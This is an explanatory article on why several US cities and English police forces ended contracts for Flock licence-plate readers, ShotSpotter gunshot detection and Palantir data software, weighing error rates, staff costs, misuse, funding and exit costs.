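The Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their Flock contract. They said they objected to terms that gave the company ownership of data collected in the city. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, said the obstacle was who owned the data and what happened to it afterwards.

The announcement followed an audit by the city's inspector general, which The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) describes. In two months, police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen, a rate of about 970 a year.

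The cost of the staff time can only be guessed. If each mistake took two officers half an hour at $60 an hour each, 970 mistakes would cost about $58,000 a year. A settlement like the $495,000 San Francisco paid Denise Green over a misread plate would equal about eight and a half years of those staff costs. The main financial risk is therefore that officers draw their guns on someone during one of the 970 investigations.

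The city would also need the number of correct alerts over the same two months to judge the cameras' precision. A department with thousands of correct alerts might reasonably accept 161 wrong ones if officers handled them gently.

Errors may have weakened support for the contract, but they don't seem to have been the deciding factor. The department was still negotiating with Flock in September, so it probably didn't think the mistakes made the cameras useless. The civilian commission that oversees the police had already voted in July to require public input and its own approval before any new plate-reader contract.

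### Plymouth: a journalist's car

Plymouth, Minnesota, is the clearest case of an error ending a contract. Police there stopped Joel Feder, who writes about cars for The Drive, after the city's cameras wrongly flagged the car he was driving. The city then cancelled its contract with Flock (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*).

Unless the driver sues, a stop like this adds only about $40 to the yearly account, the cost of two officers for 20 minutes. The city still gave up a system it was already paying for, which suggests that officials saw the stop as a sign of wider problems or worried about the publicity. Most drivers whom police stop by mistake can't tell a national audience about it, so a similar error elsewhere may not affect the contract.

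### San Diego: suspected misuse by an officer

San Diego's city council voted unanimously on 16 November 2026 to end its Flock contract and turn off the cameras. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026) reports that several members had changed sides around the time it emerged that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence.

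The timing makes the suspected misuse a likely cause, though members may have had other reasons. More accurate plate readers would not have prevented this kind of misuse, because they also make it easier to stalk someone.

Preventing misuse takes staff time that a department might not budget for. ABC News reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 Flock searches and flagged 85 for a closer look. Some of those were for legitimate police work, including murder and stolen car cases. If the first review took five minutes per search and each flagged search took another hour, the audit would take about 148 hours and cost $8,900 at $60 an hour. Some cities pay about that much to run three cameras for a year.

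A cheaper audit could check a random sample of searches. This might still deter misuse, but it would be less likely to catch an officer who looked up just one person.

### State decisions and the value of a network

Opposition to Flock comes from both parties. Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day in August (Gioino 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). The strongest state restrictions came from Republican governments. Texas governor Greg Abbott blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August, and three days later Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways.

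The Texas governor's order showed how much some contracts depended on state money. According to The Record, a state agency had taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a network of cameras. After the order, Stephens County dropped its plan to install Flock cameras, and the city of Hewitt ended its contract because it had lost state funding. Neither was willing to use its own money instead, at least at short notice.

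Cancellations can also make the cameras less valuable to the departments that remain. Flock customers can search one another's records, so each one that leaves reduces the number of places where the others can look for a wanted car. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing the contract, calling the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

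Suppose a city solves 20 extra cases a year with plate readers, ten through its own cameras and ten through its neighbours' (invented figures). If half of the neighbours' cameras are shut off, it can expect to solve 15. Its licence fee stays the same, so the fee per extra case rises by a third. That could lead another city to cancel its contract, though a department that mostly searches its own cameras would notice little change.

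### What it costs to leave

Cancelling a contract doesn't necessarily remove the cameras. A month after Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled, Flock still had not said when it would collect its equipment, so the police chief unplugged the cameras. Other cities in the state have had similar disputes, according to *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* (Charles, 2026). Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do.

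A camera shutdown may not be permanent either. Berkeley's oversight board says Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police ordered it shut down. The police learned of this from a resident. Somebody therefore has to check that the cameras are off, which takes staff time after the benefits have ended.

Missing a contract's notice deadline can be expensive. New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave Flock written notice on 8 October, 35 days before its contract expired on 12 November (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). Under terms like those in Bloomington, Indiana, a city that gave notice a week later would have had to pay for another two years.

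A city may also pay for cameras it no longer uses. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had its cameras deactivated in September 2026, although its contract runs into 2027. At $3,000 per camera per year, ten idle cameras cost $2,500 a month unless the vendor agrees to a refund. That is small compared with a legal settlement, and a city that expects to pay it either way should ignore it when deciding whether to turn the cameras off.

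Some cities are switching vendors instead of giving up plate readers, though privacy experts think the alternatives are no better, according to *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026). Switching may solve a dispute about data ownership. It is less likely to reduce the cost of errors, because officers still have to check each match and a new camera can't correct an out-of-date stolen-car list. The department also has to retrain its staff and may lose access to its old records. EFF warns that such switching costs make a city more dependent on its vendor with each renewal.

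Other councils have refused to replace Flock's plate readers with another vendor's. Albany turned down a Motorola contract that would have given it fewer cameras, and Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to switch to Axon. Officials who refuse a replacement are more likely than those who switch vendors to have objected to plate readers themselves and not just to Flock.

### Chicago and ShotSpotter

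Chicago's decision to end gunshot detection came more from one politician than from broad public pressure. During his 2023 campaign for mayor, Brandon Johnson promised to drop ShotSpotter. His campaign called the system unreliable and linked it to the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in 2021 after police responded to an alert.

Johnson announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew the contract, then extended it through the summer. The police superintendent and most of the council wanted to keep the sensors, and in September 2024 aldermen voted 33 to 14 for a measure meant to save them. Johnson said the council could not make him sign a contract, and the sensors were turned off that month.

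Reliability was central to his case, but the alert in the Toledo shooting was not false. Prosecutors said a man with the boy had just fired a gun. The harm came from what happened when officers arrived, so more accurate sensors would not have prevented it.

Lawsuits seem to have mattered less. In 2022 a Chicago man, Michael Williams, sued the city after spending almost a year in jail on a murder charge that relied partly on ShotSpotter evidence. His case gave opponents a powerful example. But the city's ShotSpotter contract cost about $11 million a year, far more than any known settlement over a single false match, so its price was a stronger financial argument than the risk of being sued.

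Staff time was part of the debate by the end, but it was probably not the original reason for cancelling. The city's inspector general had reported in 2021 that few alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. The study linking the sensors to slower responses to urgent 911 calls appeared in 2024, after Johnson had made his promise. The estimate that the sensors might be saving lives, which was the best argument for keeping them, also appeared that year.

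The outcome depended heavily on who controlled the contract. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract, but the mayor, Mike Johnston, extended it. In Chicago, the mayor ended the use of a tool that the council wanted to keep. Neither decision is a good measure of how much the city's elected officials as a group valued the technology.

### The Palantir pilots in England

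Palantir, an American company, sells software that lets staff search and analyse records from separate databases in one place. In September 2026 five police forces in the East Midlands of England left a pilot of the software after pressure on their funding and an assessment of the pilot. Another pilot, in the east of England, continued.

Neither reason for leaving was a wrongful arrest or a lawsuit. A data platform can still lead to a wrongful arrest, for example by merging the records of two people with the same name, and the mistake may pass into an intelligence report with no sign of where it came from. A plate reader's errors are easier to check because anyone can compare its photograph with the car.

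Such a platform could have saved staff time or added to it. Its main promised benefit is fewer hours spent searching separate systems, but somebody has to connect the databases, correct old records and check the links the software makes. Counting only the faster searches would exaggerate the time saved.

Funding pressure can end a data platform contract even if the platform is worth its cost. Suppose a platform costs £300,000 a year and saves 10,000 staff hours, worth £400,000 at £40 an hour (invented figures). The force gains £100,000 on paper, but its salary bill stays the same, so its budget is £300,000 worse off. It can recover that money only by cutting overtime or employing fewer people. A force that has to balance its budget this year can save £300,000 by cancelling the contract.

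The two regions' decisions therefore don't show whether the software worked. One region may have had more money, or its forces may have been more willing to cut spending when staff hours were saved. A fair comparison would need the same measures from both pilots, including the hours staff spent preparing data and correcting mistakes.
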